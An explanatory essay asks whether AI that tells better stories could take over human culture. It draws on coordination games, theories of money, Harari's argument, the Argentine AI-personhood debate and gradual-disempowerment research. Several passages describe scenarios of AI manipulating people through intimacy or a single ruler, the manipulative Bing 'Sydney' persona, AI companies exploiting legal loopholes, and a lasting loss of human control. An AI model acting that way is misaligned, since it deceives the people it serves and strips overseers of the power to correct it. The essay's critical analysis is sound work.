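# Could AI that tells better stories than people take over culture? The case for and against

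## How stories help large societies cooperate

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. They write fiction, speeches, prayers and news reports on request. The debate is about whether they could take over human culture if they came to tell stories better than people do. Storytelling here means making narratives, true or invented, that give people a sense of who they are, what has happened and what others will do. Examples include a nation's history and a central bank's account of where prices are heading.

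The worry that AI could take over culture starts from the claim that shared stories sustain social order, meaning stable patterns of cooperation among strangers, such as money, law, elections and religious authority. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that machines will take over whatever consists of words, said in a 2024 interview with the IMF that chimpanzees cooperate only in very small numbers, while humans can cooperate in unlimited numbers because they can trust strangers who believe the same stories. Sceptics answer that incentives and enforcement hold a society together, whatever stories people tell about it. Both sides need to explain how a story gets strangers to cooperate, and a very small game provides most of the explanation.

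### Expecting the other person to turn up

Ana and Ben can each fish from the shore or go to the jetty at dawn to take out a boat that needs two people. Fishing from the shore earns 3, whatever the other person does. Going out together earns each of them 4. If only one of them goes to the jetty, that person earns 0.

| Ana's earnings | Ben cooperates | Ben acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 4 | 0 |
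| Ana acts alone | 3 | 3 |

Ana thinks Ben will turn up with probability p. Cooperating is worth 4p to her on average, and acting alone is worth 3, so she does better by going to the jetty only if 4p > 3, or p is above 75%. The same calculation applies to Ben.

Suppose each person thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will cooperate. Cooperation is then worth 2.4, less than staying on the shore, so both stay, although both would rather be in the boat together. Now somebody tells the whole village a story about how people here have always kept their word at the jetty. If the story raises each person's estimate to 90%, cooperation is worth 3.6 and both go. The story has changed only their estimates of each other, not how kind they are, how much they want fish, or the payoffs in the table.

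Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, both people in the boat or both on the shore, and in either one nobody gains by switching alone. Moving from one to the other takes coordination, which means that people choose compatible actions because each expects the others to do so. The story didn't have to be true when the village first heard it, because it comes true once both people believe it and act on it. A rumour can have the opposite effect and push two people at 90% back to 60%.

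It matters that the village heard the story together. If Ana had heard it alone, she would have known that Ben's estimate of her was still 60%, so she would have expected him on the shore and stayed there herself. If both had heard it separately, each unaware that the other had, the same reasoning would have kept them both on the shore. They need common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student happens to know that the teacher will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but everyone now knows that everyone else knows.

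Some failures to cooperate work differently. If Ana instead earned 5 by staying on the shore while Ben went to the jetty, staying there would be better for her whatever Ben did (5 against 4, or 3 against 0), and no story about Ben's intentions could change that. This is a free-rider problem, and the usual solution is a penalty. In *Rational Ritual*, a game theorist's study of public ceremonies, Chwe (2001) points out that penalties bring back the first kind of problem, because people usually join in punishing only if they expect others to.

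Experiments support the main prediction, but the results are noisy. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) paired participants as a butcher and a baker, who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work together for a higher one, which they earned only if their partner made the same choice. The researchers varied how the players learned that working together would pay more. By Thomas's rounded figures in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% tried to cooperate when each knew privately, about 50% with shared knowledge, and 85% when a loudspeaker told both at once. FORRT's replication atlas has an entry, also titled *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, on a later repeat in which 39%, 43%, 55% and 70% chose to work together as knowledge rose through four levels. Cooperation still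 increased with each level, but the gap between the lowest and highest fell from about 70 points to 31, and the replicators excluded more participants (345) than they kept (247).

Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, found a contrary result. They advised pairs of players to choose the option that was best for both, and varied what each player knew about whether the other had seen the advice. Weaker forms of shared knowledge were enough to help, and one of them worked better than full common knowledge. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because Ana only needs an estimate above 75%, however she reaches it, rather than certainty about an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

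People seem to use a shortcut to judge what others believe about each other's beliefs. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) had participants read about two characters and an event, such as a car crash. Participants then rated how sure they were of what each character believed about the other's beliefs. When both characters had watched the crash in each other's presence, participants were 87.7% confident that the characters knew of it, and still 72.5% confident about beliefs about beliefs stacked six deep, which hardly anyone can hold in mind. They treated "it happened in front of everybody" as enough to justify the deeper beliefs. They also misapplied this shortcut in 23.3% of cases, where they thought stacked beliefs of any depth were justified for a character who didn't know that their neighbour had learned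 of the event. The researchers suggest that such errors help to explain bubbles and bank runs.

### Two accounts of a banknote

An institution is a set of rules, usually backed by rewards and penalties, that people follow because they expect others to follow them. Philosophers disagree about what ultimately sustains these rules, and their usual example is a banknote.

One answer is collective belief. The philosopher John Searle's formula for an institution is "X counts as Y in C", where C is the context. For example, a piece of paper issued by the government's printing bureau (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). The bill is money because people collectively accept it as money, not because of anything in the paper or ink. People can accept almost anything; in medieval Finland, as Hindriks and Guala note in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (2014), squirrel pelts were money.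 Harari put it more bluntly when he told the IMF that money is a fiction and that "when people stop believing in the story, everything collapses."

The rival answer goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 described conventions as solutions to coordination problems like Ana and Ben's. Drivers do not care which side of the road they use so long as everyone uses the same one, and once everyone does, nobody gains by switching. Guala (2021), in *Money as an Institution and Money as an Object*, applies this to cash. A shopkeeper takes a euro note because other people will take it tomorrow, much as the French drive on the right mainly to avoid collisions and only secondarily to avoid fines. Guala's test case is hyperinflation, when a state can order shops to accept a currency that loses value by the hour, but shopkeepers ask for dollars anyway and the state would probably fail to stop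 them. Guala calls such an institution a rule in equilibrium, meaning a rule that people have reason to follow given that others do.

The two accounts usually agree, but they differ about what happens when someone stops believing the story. Suppose a shopkeeper reads Harari and becomes convinced that a banknote is worthless paper with a story attached. On the belief account, money has lost a believer, but on the equilibrium account nothing changes, because the shopkeeper still expects the baker to take the note and so keeps accepting notes. The note would fall out of use if people widely expected the baker to refuse it.

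Written rules have the same weakness. Hindriks and Guala observe that many American highways post a limit of 65 miles per hour, but traffic runs at up to 75 because drivers know the police tolerate small excesses.

Hindriks and Guala argue that the two accounts fit together. They say Searle's formula for money joins a rule about what has the status (these bills are money) to a rule about what the status involves (money is a medium of exchange). Without the word "money", the two rules reduce to an instruction to accept these bills in exchange for goods. The word saves thought but adds no behaviour. Searle rejects this reduction because he thinks acceptance creates rights and duties, which no pattern of mutually convenient behaviour can produce. A promise, for example, binds the person who made it even if most other people break theirs.

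The equilibrium account still leaves a role for storytellers. Males of one woodland butterfly settle disputes over patches of sunlight by a fixed rule, that whoever arrived first keeps the patch, and they cannot adopt another. People can, because they put rules into symbols, which lets them imagine an arrangement nobody yet follows and propose it to each other. But the storyteller's job is harder than the phrase "shared fictions" suggests, because convincing people one by one is not enough. The storyteller has to change what they expect of each other, more or less at the same time.

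### Why the audience has to see the audience

Chwe argues that public rituals help people coordinate by letting each person know what others have seen. Scholars usually explain a coronation or a parade by its content, such as the sacred symbols and the virtues on display, but Chwe adds that its publicity matters too. When Elizabeth I toured England, each onlooker saw both the queen and the crowd watching her, and knew that towns along the route had seen or would see the same. Obeying a ruler is a coordination problem because each person is readier to obey, or to rebel, when others will too.

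The price of a loaf of bread in Egypt had been fixed for years when Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977 and met major riots. Later governments learned from this and instead shrank the loaf gradually and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Anyone could notice a smaller loaf at home, but nobody could tell how many others had noticed. When a price rise is announced to the whole country, people know that others have heard about it too.

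People can be very wrong about what others think. In a 1972 survey that Chwe cites, 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most white people in their area favoured it. Announcing the 15% figure where everyone could hear it might have changed how people behaved, even if nobody changed their own view of segregation.

How a message is delivered therefore matters as much as its content. During the 1996 Republican primary, callers working for Bob Dole's campaign phoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesman defended the calls by saying they repeated what was in the television commercials. Chwe replies that a viewer of a commercial knows others are watching it, while a voter on the phone has little idea whether anyone else got the call. A language model talking with one user at a time is like the phone calls, unless its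 users know that everyone else is hearing much the same thing.

### Storytellers among the Agta

One field study has looked at whether people cooperate more where there are good storytellers. For *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) worked with the Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering in the north-east of Luzon in the Philippines. Three elders told the researchers four tales. In one, the sun (male) and the moon (female) fight over who will light the sky, prove equally strong, and agree to divide day and night between them. About 70% of the 89 stories the team gathered from seven forager societies dealt with how people should behave towards one another.

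For the main test, 297 people in 18 camps named the best storytellers in their camp, choosing as many as they liked. Separately, 290 adults played a game for rice. Each player got a set of tokens, each worth about a meal, and decided in private whether to keep each token or give it to a particular camp-mate. Players kept 62.6% on average. People gave more away in camps where storytellers received more nominations. After the researchers adjusted for camp size, kinship and district, each extra percentage point in the average person's share of nominations was associated with a 2.2-point increase in the share of rice given away (95% interval roughly 0.5 to 3.8).

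Storytellers benefited too. The odds that someone would choose a skilled storyteller as a future camp-mate were nearly double those for a less skilled one, a bigger advantage than having a reputation for fishing. Skilled storytellers also had, on average, about half a child more than other people of the same age and sex.

Smith and colleagues call their findings "largely correlational" and say that close-knit camps may simply tell more stories. They propose an experiment in which some people hear a cooperative tale before a shared task. Because people could name as many or as few storytellers as they liked, the measure of storytelling skill may also partly reflect how freely they praise their neighbours. In some camps everyone named somebody, while in one camp 62.5% named no one. The team interprets this as a real difference in skill, but camps whose members think well of each other might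 both give more praise and share more rice.

The rice game also differs from Ana and Ben's because giving rice away leaves the giver with less whatever the others do, so it measures generosity more directly than coordination. An average camp has 49 people, nearly all of whom know each other. The study gives modest support to the idea that storytelling and cooperation are associated in small groups, but it cannot show that a better storyteller could redirect the money or the law of a country of strangers.

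### What "better" and "take over" could mean

The Agta study is also useful because it separately measured several qualities that people lump together when they talk about "good storytellers." The researchers asked who told the best stories and whose opinions people listened to most in camp discussions. The reputations they measured overlapped only weakly, so someone can be the best storyteller in camp without being the person others listen to most.

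A claim that machines are "better at storytelling" could likewise mean four things. It could mean that readers prefer a machine's stories to a human's, or that the machine's stories change more minds. It could also mean that people accept what the machine says because they trust it as an authority, as they do a judge or a priest, or that its stories get groups to act together by raising many people's expectations of each other past the threshold at once.

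Success on one of these counts is weak evidence of success on another. A thriller can delight a million readers without changing their opinions. A court ruling can settle who owns a house even though almost everyone who reads it finds it boring. A rumour about a bank can empty it within hours even if the rumour has no clear source and few depositors believe the bank is unsound, because those who think it is sound still expect the others to withdraw their money.

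"Taking over culture" also needs careful definition, because it covers outcomes of very different severity. The mildest is disruption of existing institutions, in which trust in news, courts or elections falls for a time but societies can recover. Harari expects this kind of disruption, telling the IMF that a major change in communication technology brings a "social and political earthquake". A second outcome is displacement of human authors, in which machines write most of the stories that people read. This could ruin a profession, but editors, voters and congregations could still choose among the stories and go back to human writers. The gravest outcome is cultural takeover, a lasting loss of human control over culture in which machines mainly determine which stories, norms and beliefs spread, and people can no longer correct this.

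These outcomes require AI stories to be "better" in different ways. If readers prefer machine-written stories and those stories are cheap, human authors could lose most of their audience without anyone changing their political or religious beliefs. A takeover would require far more, because machines would need authority or the power to move groups, and people would have to lose the means of finding out together that they dislike where things are going. As long as people can still say so in front of each other, they can change course at the same moment, as Ana and Ben did.

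## Harari's argument that machines will take over whatever is made of words

In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay first published in the *Economist* in 2023, Harari warns that people could end up behind "a curtain of illusions" that they could neither tear away nor notice. That would be cultural takeover, because people who cannot see that something is wrong cannot agree to change it. Harari has since argued for this view in a book and in many speeches and interviews, but not step by step. Pieced together from these sources, his argument has five premises and a conclusion.

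1. People rule the planet because they can cooperate in very large numbers, and strangers cooperate because they share stories.
2. Those stories are made of language, and so are the laws, scriptures and bank ledgers that people have built on them.
3. AI is becoming better at language than people are.
4. Unlike the printing press or the radio, AI can come up with ideas and make decisions of its own.
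5. Whatever is made of language will come under the control of whoever uses language best.
6. So control of culture may pass from people to AI.

Harari states the first four premises openly. He rarely defends the fifth separately, but the conclusion does not follow without it. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI already puts words in order better than many people do, and went straight on to say that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

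### Stories, words and coffee machines

Harari supports the first premise with the example of the atom bomb in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus* (2024). A brilliant physicist can't build a bomb alone. She needs miners to dig the uranium, engineers to build the reactor and farmers to feed everybody, and Harari thinks it takes a religion or an ideology to bind millions of people to such a project. That religion or ideology is a story that, unlike the physics, doesn't have to be true. A sceptic would reply that the miners turn up because someone pays them. Harari counts money as a story too, but that answer would not satisfy anyone who accepts Guala's account of money.

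Harari's second premise is that institutions are made of words. Human rights are not in anyone's DNA, he writes, and more than 90% of money is just digital information, so its value comes from the stories that bankers and finance ministers tell about it. He names Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff as people who were poor at creating real value but extremely capable storytellers. They are odd examples for his argument, because outsiders could eventually check their stories against withdrawals and blood tests, and courts sent all three to prison for fraud when the stories proved false.

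In *The next 50 years*, a talk from about July, Harari (2026) says that AI already writes better than most people, and that he would not be surprised if it wrote much better than he does within ten years. Some people dismiss language models as glorified autocomplete because they predict the next word. In response, Harari suggests watching your own thoughts and trying to catch where the next word comes from. Most people can't, which shows how little they know about how they produce words, but it doesn't show that brains and language models produce words in the same way.

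The fourth premise depends on a distinction between a tool, which people direct, and an agent, which makes decisions and invents things that its makers did not foresee. Gutenberg decided to print the Bible, and his press could neither choose a different book nor write one. Harari gave his fullest account of agents in the Tanner Lecture at Linacre College, Oxford, in May 2026. 新浪网's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026) is a slightly shortened Chinese translation of the lecture. He said that a coffee machine is a tool if it makes espresso when someone presses a button. If it has watched a customer for weeks, predicts that she wants an espresso and makes one before she asks, it has started to decide for itself. If it announces the next day that it has invented a drink called Bestpresso, it is an agent, whether or not it is conscious. Harari knows of no such machine on the market. His real example comes from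 board games. In an interview with Jiménez Barca (2026), *Yuval Noah Harari*, he said that Google's AlphaGo beat the world Go champion in 2016 by inventing a new way to play.

Critics reply that a game board is a tiny artificial world and a chess program would be helpless in a jungle. Harari answers that a person would be just as helpless on Mars, because every intelligence depends on surroundings it did not create. He adds that people have spent thousands of years filling theirs with words, records and procedures, which exhaust people but suit machines. Neely (2026), in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, reports an example from a talk in Milan that appeared in October: a banker who cannot use an axe can still clear a forest by writing documents and moving them through a financial system. The example shows how far words can reach, but the documents work only because the people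 who cut down the trees expect the bank to pay.

### How words could become power

One way machines could gain power is through a new religion. Followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, collected anonymous online messages called "q drops" and studied them as a sacred text. As far as Harari knows, people wrote all of them and bots only helped to spread them. He thinks machines may soon write the texts for new cults, and he notes that religions have always claimed a non-human source for their holy books. A shared text helps members of a movement coordinate, because they know the others are reading it too. The texts may not need to be well written, though. The q drops were short and cryptic, and followers supplied much of the story by interpreting them together.

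Harari argues that AI can influence people individually, through intimacy. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that LaMDA, the chatbot he was working on, had become sentient. He lost his job over the claim. Harari thinks the claim was probably false, but is struck by how much Lemoine risked for a chatbot. A machine can inspire such attachment without feeling anything, and whoever runs it could use millions of these attachments to promote products or candidates. Arguing with a bot is pointless because it has no opinions to change, yet it can keep refining its message. By 2026 Harari was more worried about children who may talk mostly to AI from birth. Lemoine's case also shows a limit of this influence, since his devotion gave LaMDA no power over Google.

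A single trusted AI adviser could reach much further. Harari asks why people who put every question to one AI would still use a search engine, read a newspaper or look at an advertisement. Such an adviser could hold the power that editors used to have. In *The next 50 years* he says a newspaper editor picks ten items out of a million events and so decides what millions of people will discuss the next day. Lenin and Mussolini both edited newspapers before they ruled countries, and algorithms now do the editors' job on TikTok, Instagram and X. An AI adviser that gave everyone the same account of the day could likewise put a subject before a whole country at once. If it tailored its answers to each user, it would work more like the Dole campaign's phone calls.

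Harari thinks AI could gain authority in law and in religions of the book through expertise. At Davos, he said that Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, and that people have authority in it only because they learn those words. An AI can remember every Jewish book, he argued, which no rabbi can do. He made the same point in Oxford about lawyers, who can't remember every law, and accountants, who can't remember every transaction in a bank. But rabbis who know the same passages still disagree about them, so a better memory would not settle their disputes. A congregation also follows its own rabbi partly because it chose that person.

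Legal personhood would give a machine standing directly. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold property, file lawsuits and enjoy rights such as free speech. Corporations have this status in many countries, as do some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. Harari said at Davos that legal personhood has been a convenient fiction until now because human executives or trustees made the decisions, but an AI could make them itself.

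On 7 June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a new legal category for companies that need no human shareholders or managers. Harari (2026), in *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, objected that such companies would be well equipped to exploit legal loopholes and hard to stop from breaking the law. He added that they could sue people and donate to political campaigns. Milei answered in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that a company with legal personality has assets that its victims can claim, and that a court can dissolve it. He argued that if AI firms are riskier than human ones, the case for giving them this status is stronger. He also saw a tension between Harari's fear that an AI will be reckless because nobody can send it to prison and his fear that it will do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI company would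 amount to death. Milei reasoned that if an AI would go that far to avoid bankruptcy, the law can deter it.

Milei is right that legal personality brings duties as well as rights. But his answer works only while courts and legislatures stay independent of the companies they supervise, and a company that can file lawsuits around the clock and fund candidates has ways to influence both. Argentina's draft law does not go as far as the announcement, since it still requires humans, including a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply, according to legal analyses reported by The Next Web (2026).

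### From propaganda to paperwork

In 2023 Harari worried mainly about persuasion. *AI Devouring Human Culture* (Berkowitz, 2023) quotes a March 2023 essay that forecast a flood of machine-made political speeches, manifestos and holy books, and said people might no longer run the US presidential race by 2028. In the *Economist* essay, Harari asked readers to imagine the 2024 race with tools that could mass-produce political content and fake news.

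Harari set out a broader theory in *Nexus*. He told Noema magazine that a society needs to know some truth to function, but it also needs order and usually puts order first. Truth is expensive to establish, complicated and often painful, while fiction is cheap and can be made simple and flattering. More information therefore doesn't bring more truth by itself, and societies have to pay courts, newspapers and universities to look for it. A machine that writes for almost nothing makes fiction even cheaper, though it may also make facts cheaper to check.

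In the same interview Harari warned dictators against AI. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, he said, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An AI would have to win over many people and offices to control a democracy, but it would have to manipulate only one person to control a dictatorship, and Harari thinks paranoid rulers are easy to manipulate. Private persuasion could be enough in a dictatorship, because everyone else already expects orders to come from the top.

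By then Harari's argument also covered bureaucracy, including AIs in banks and companies that decide who gets a loan or a job. Gardels, in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, reports that Harari told an audience in Los Angeles in September 2024 to fear banal AI bureaucrats more than rogue robots. Harari made bureaucracy central to the Oxford lecture. He said that large-scale cooperation depends on officials, bankers, lawyers and priests, who build trust among strangers. Because those jobs consist of handling words and records, he argued, AI is naturally suited to them. He expects that within a few years millions of AI officials will decide who gets a loan, a university place or a prison sentence. His best example so far is social media, where very simple algorithms learned that the easiest way to hold people's attention was to provoke hatred, fear or greed.

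Harari said that once AI controls the flow of trust, people might stop trusting each other and trust only algorithms, or AIs might learn to trust one another and form banks and churches that no human understands. Neither outcome requires AIs to rebel, and according to Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, an English summary of the lecture, he expects them to settle into existing bureaucracies instead.

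Harari often returned to the problem of understanding during the rest of 2026. A horse can see its owner sell it for a few gold coins but doesn't know what money is, and Harari thinks people could soon understand finance just as little. In July he added that language may be freeing itself from the apes that invented it. The philosopher Žižek (2026), in *HARARI’S 2030s*, shares that premise but expects 2030 to surprise even people who accept Harari's forecasts. In November, in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, discussed whether far greater intelligence would make the world harder to understand.

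The 2023 version of Harari's argument concerns propaganda, which has to change people's minds to work. The 2026 version concerns paperwork, which doesn't, because a loan officer can refuse applicants without persuading them of anything. Evidence that people are hard to persuade therefore counts heavily against the 2023 version but hardly at all against the 2026 one. The later version is also less about storytelling. Keeping records and applying rules takes a different skill with language from moving a crowd, though the phrase "made of words" covers both.

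### Does the best user of words win?

The fifth premise is the weak one. Suppose a law professor finds a judgment poorly reasoned and writes a much better one. The judge's version still decides who keeps the house, because the judge holds an office and a bailiff will evict the loser if they refuse to leave. A judgment is made entirely of words, but writing better than the judge doesn't give anyone control over it.

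Harari's phrasing at Davos leaves some room for doubt, because his claims about law, books and religion were conditional. If laws are made of words, he said, AI will take over the legal system. He also raised the objection that words point to something beyond themselves. In the Bible the Word becomes flesh, and according to the Tao Te Ching the truth that people can put into words is not the absolute truth. Believers have always argued about whether the letter or the spirit matters more, and Harari expects this to become an argument between machines and people. In a London conversation in October, published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said everyone should ask whether they are made of words or of something beyond words. This does not address the example of the bailiff, because offices and evictions are ordinary social facts, with nothing mystical about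 them.

Harari gave a better answer at Davos, almost in passing. Engineers can make weapons and soldiers can use them, he said, but to build an army "you need to convince thousands of strangers to cooperate", and that takes words. The same reasoning applies to the court. The bailiff acts on a written order and a promise of wages, and the judge holds office because somebody signed an appointment, so enforcement also depends on language.

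This is half right, because force does depend on coordination, as Chwe's point about punishment implies, and coordination among strangers usually takes words. But that only shows that words are necessary for power, and the fifth premise is that the *best* words are sufficient for it. Soldiers obey a mediocre general and ignore an eloquent stranger because each expects the others to obey the general, and a better speech will rarely change all those expectations at once.

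The bureaucratic version avoids this difficulty, because AI doesn't have to overthrow a general who hands over the work. Harari compares this to a partly legendary episode in fifth-century Britain, when King Vortigern hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots, and the mercenaries then took the country. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, considers Harari's forecasts speculative but accepts the narrower point that a system gains real power inside a company as soon as its output can trigger payments, approvals or other decisions, even if nobody thinks of it as an agent. On this account, AI gets its power because people give it authority, and its eloquence matters only so far as it makes them willing to do so. A bank that lets an AI approve loans can, in principle, withdraw that authority.

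Much then depends on whether the bank could still do so ten years later. Harari's comparison with the horse is his reason for doubting it. If nobody at the bank understands the lending system any more, nobody can tell which of its decisions are wrong. A bank that went back to slower human staff might also lose customers to rivals. To support the conclusion, a fifth premise would have to be that institutions will hand their decisions to AI, that people will go on obeying those institutions, and that they will lose the ability to check or reverse what the AI decides. AI's skill with words makes the handover more likely, but we can infer much less from it about whether people will keep obeying or could reverse the decisions.

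### Sprinters and financial advisers

Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the Davos session, doubted that people would prefer a machine's work just because it was better. In Digital Watch's transcript, she said we would value a robot that outran Usain Bolt less than we value Bolt. She said people enjoy the Olympics, even though animals and machines can outperform the athletes, because people care about the struggle behind the result. She thought the same might be true of writing, and told Harari she would value his book more than one by an AI.

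Harari first replied that people define themselves by thinking, but never defined themselves by running because they always knew that cheetahs were faster. That explains why losing to a machine at thinking would hurt more, but not why readers would switch to the machine. In his second reply, he asked which financial consultant you would follow, a woman whose life story you can empathise with or an AI that has no life story or emotions but gives better advice.

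An investor wants a good return and doesn't care whether a person or a machine earns it, while a spectator at a race wants to watch a person run. A eulogy is more like the race, because mourners want to hear from somebody who knew the dead. A trial combines both, since a defendant wants the correct verdict but also wants somebody to be accountable for a wrong one. Harari's reply is therefore convincing for much of the office work in his later lectures, but weaker for the novels and sermons that his slogan also covers. Experiments can test how much readers care about human authorship, but readers can act on that preference only if they know whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

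### What Harari would do

The first regulation that Harari proposed in 2023 would require AI to disclose that it is AI. He argued that democracy is a conversation, and that it ends when citizens cannot tell whether they are talking to a person or a machine. The rule would help against bots that pose as voters, and it would help Tracey decide which book to buy. It would do little about intimacy with AI, since Lemoine knew that LaMDA was an AI, or about advisers that people consult because they are AI. Nor would disclosure change an AI's decision to turn down a loan application.

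He also wanted safety checks before companies release powerful systems, similar to drug approval in the United States. Some worried that this would leave democracies behind dictatorships, but he answered that unregulated AI would cause social chaos, which helps autocrats. By 2024 he was emphasizing what he calls self-correcting mechanisms more. He told Noema that elections are not enough on their own, because a government that controls the courts and the media can hold them and win every time. Self-correcting mechanisms fit the danger of cultural takeover best, because they protect people's ability to notice and undo mistakes.

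His proposals in 2026 were more varied. In *The next 50 years* he estimated that AI developers spend about $100 making their systems more powerful for every $1 they spend on safety, and he called for a different balance. In London he told The Nerve's audience that he did not want to stop AI development. He would use existing systems in medicine and transport but not race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. "Right now, we are still in control," he said. 林 (2026) reports in *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI* that, when asked what ordinary people could do, he advised them to join communities of real people they trust.

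Refusing AI legal personhood is the remedy closest to Harari's later argument. He wants governments to decide now, because bots have acted as persons on social media for at least a decade without anyone formally agreeing to it. But even a worldwide refusal would not affect an AI that approves loans inside a bank owned by people. Neely's suggestions are more practical for that case: the bank should keep a record of the system's decisions, name a person with the authority to overrule it, and give the customer a way to appeal.

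## The argument that culture could stop depending on people

Neely's remedies for the bank assume that its customers can tell when it has treated them badly. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), first released that January as *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that AI could slowly change what people regard as bad treatment. Unlike Harari's argument, this one doesn't depend on machines being especially good with words, and it doesn't require them to scheme. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work and thinking that people used to do. Nobody has to seize power, because people may choose each step themselves for being cheaper or more pleasant.

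Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems have served people partly because they depended on people to run. Their chapter on culture borrows its terms from biology. A cultural variant is any idea, practice, story or value that one mind or machine can copy from another. Some variants spread and others die out, which is called cultural selection. Variants spread because people or machines copy them, as cooks copy a recipe, and not because ideas have goals.

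### Ideas that ruin the people who hold them

Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, illustrates the argument with a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that the dead would come back with healthier herds and expel the British, but only if her people first slaughtered their cattle and got rid of their grain. A cattle disease was spreading, which made the vision easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. As far as Kulveit knows, nobody believes the prophecy today.

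Kulveit compares the prophecy to a virus that kills its hosts too quickly to spread well. Ideas have always needed people to remember them and pass them on, so ideas that were too long to remember or that destroyed their believers tended to disappear. This limit has never been strict. Ideologies that lead one group to kill another can last for centuries, because the group that holds them survives.

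The example is weaker than it appears. A reader replied that there are now more than nine million Xhosa, so the people outlived the belief. The prophecy also predicted that the ancestors would come, which anyone could check, and they didn't. People often give up a belief that has failed in public, whether or not it has killed anyone. AI could keep an idea circulating after its believers had died, but that would not make a failed prediction more convincing.

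### What changes when machines carry ideas

Brinkmann and colleagues proposed the general theory in 2023 and called it "machine culture". According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), they argue that machines are changing all three processes by which culture evolves. AI systems create new variants, such as game strategies and scientific results. Chatbots pass variants on. Recommender systems, which choose what appears in a person's feed, change whom people learn from and so which variants spread. The theory doesn't predict whether people will be better or worse off.

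Kulveit and colleagues think people could be much worse off because AI could replace the humans in culture, whereas earlier technologies only amplified what humans made. A printing press still needed an author and a reader. If one AI writes a text, another recommends it and a third summarises it for a fourth, an idea can circulate without any person thinking about it.

Selection would then favour whatever machines handle easily. People have little patience for a contract of a million words, but two AI systems might negotiate one in an afternoon. If AIs did most of the drafting and reading, contracts, laws and scientific theories could grow until no person could follow them.

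Cultural change could also become too fast for people to adapt to. Societies usually learn to cope with a harmful practice by seeing what it does to people and then developing rules, taboos and jokes about it, which can take years. Machines could produce and test new variants far more quickly, so a new one could be spreading before anyone had worked out what was wrong with the last.

Later models also learn from AI output that ends up in their training data. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023, although nobody had programmed it. According to Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026), users tried to bring the persona out, and within weeks their conversations had spread across social media and the news, in text that was likely to end up in training data. Microsoft could restrain its own chatbot but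 couldn't withdraw the transcripts. Researchers later found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney.

Sahoo overstates the case in saying that Sydney spread "not by humans but by the AI training loop itself". By Sahoo's own account, users went looking for Sydney and journalists wrote about it, so people did much of the selecting, and training then preserved what they had found interesting.

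Kulveit's essay gives another example from May 2024, when Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. It had taken the idea from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and soon AIs were citing the article and recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit says the article had entered the training data, but an AI that cites a recent article has more likely just looked it up. In that case, what one AI says can affect what others say within days. But here too the idea kept spreading because a person, the journalist, thought it would make a good story.

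How bad the result would be depends on whether people's disempowerment is relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence over culture shrinks, though their own lives may stay comfortable or even improve. They might have better films and more patient company than anyone has today, but almost no say in which values spread. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer understand or influence culture well enough to protect their basic interests. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm. Even if people enjoyed relative disempowerment, it would be cultural takeover if they could no longer reverse it.

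### A toy model

A small model shows how machines could tip the balance. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any of these papers. Suppose a harmful idea starts with 1,000 carriers, meaning people who believe it or AI systems that repeat it. When people pass it on, some notice the harm and drop it, so the number of carriers is multiplied by 0.9 each round. When machines pass it on, the number is multiplied by 1.3. If machines do a share m of the passing on, the growth factor is

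0.9(1 − m) + 1.3m = 0.9 + 0.4m

The idea spreads if this is more than 1, which happens once m exceeds 25%.

| Machine share | Growth per round | Carriers after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 122 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 290 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 1.06 | 3,207 |
| 60% | 1.14 | 13,743 |

With a machine share of 40%, the idea more than triples, even though people still tend to reject it and still do most of the passing on. Machines can therefore sustain an idea that would die out among people alone, even when they are in the minority.

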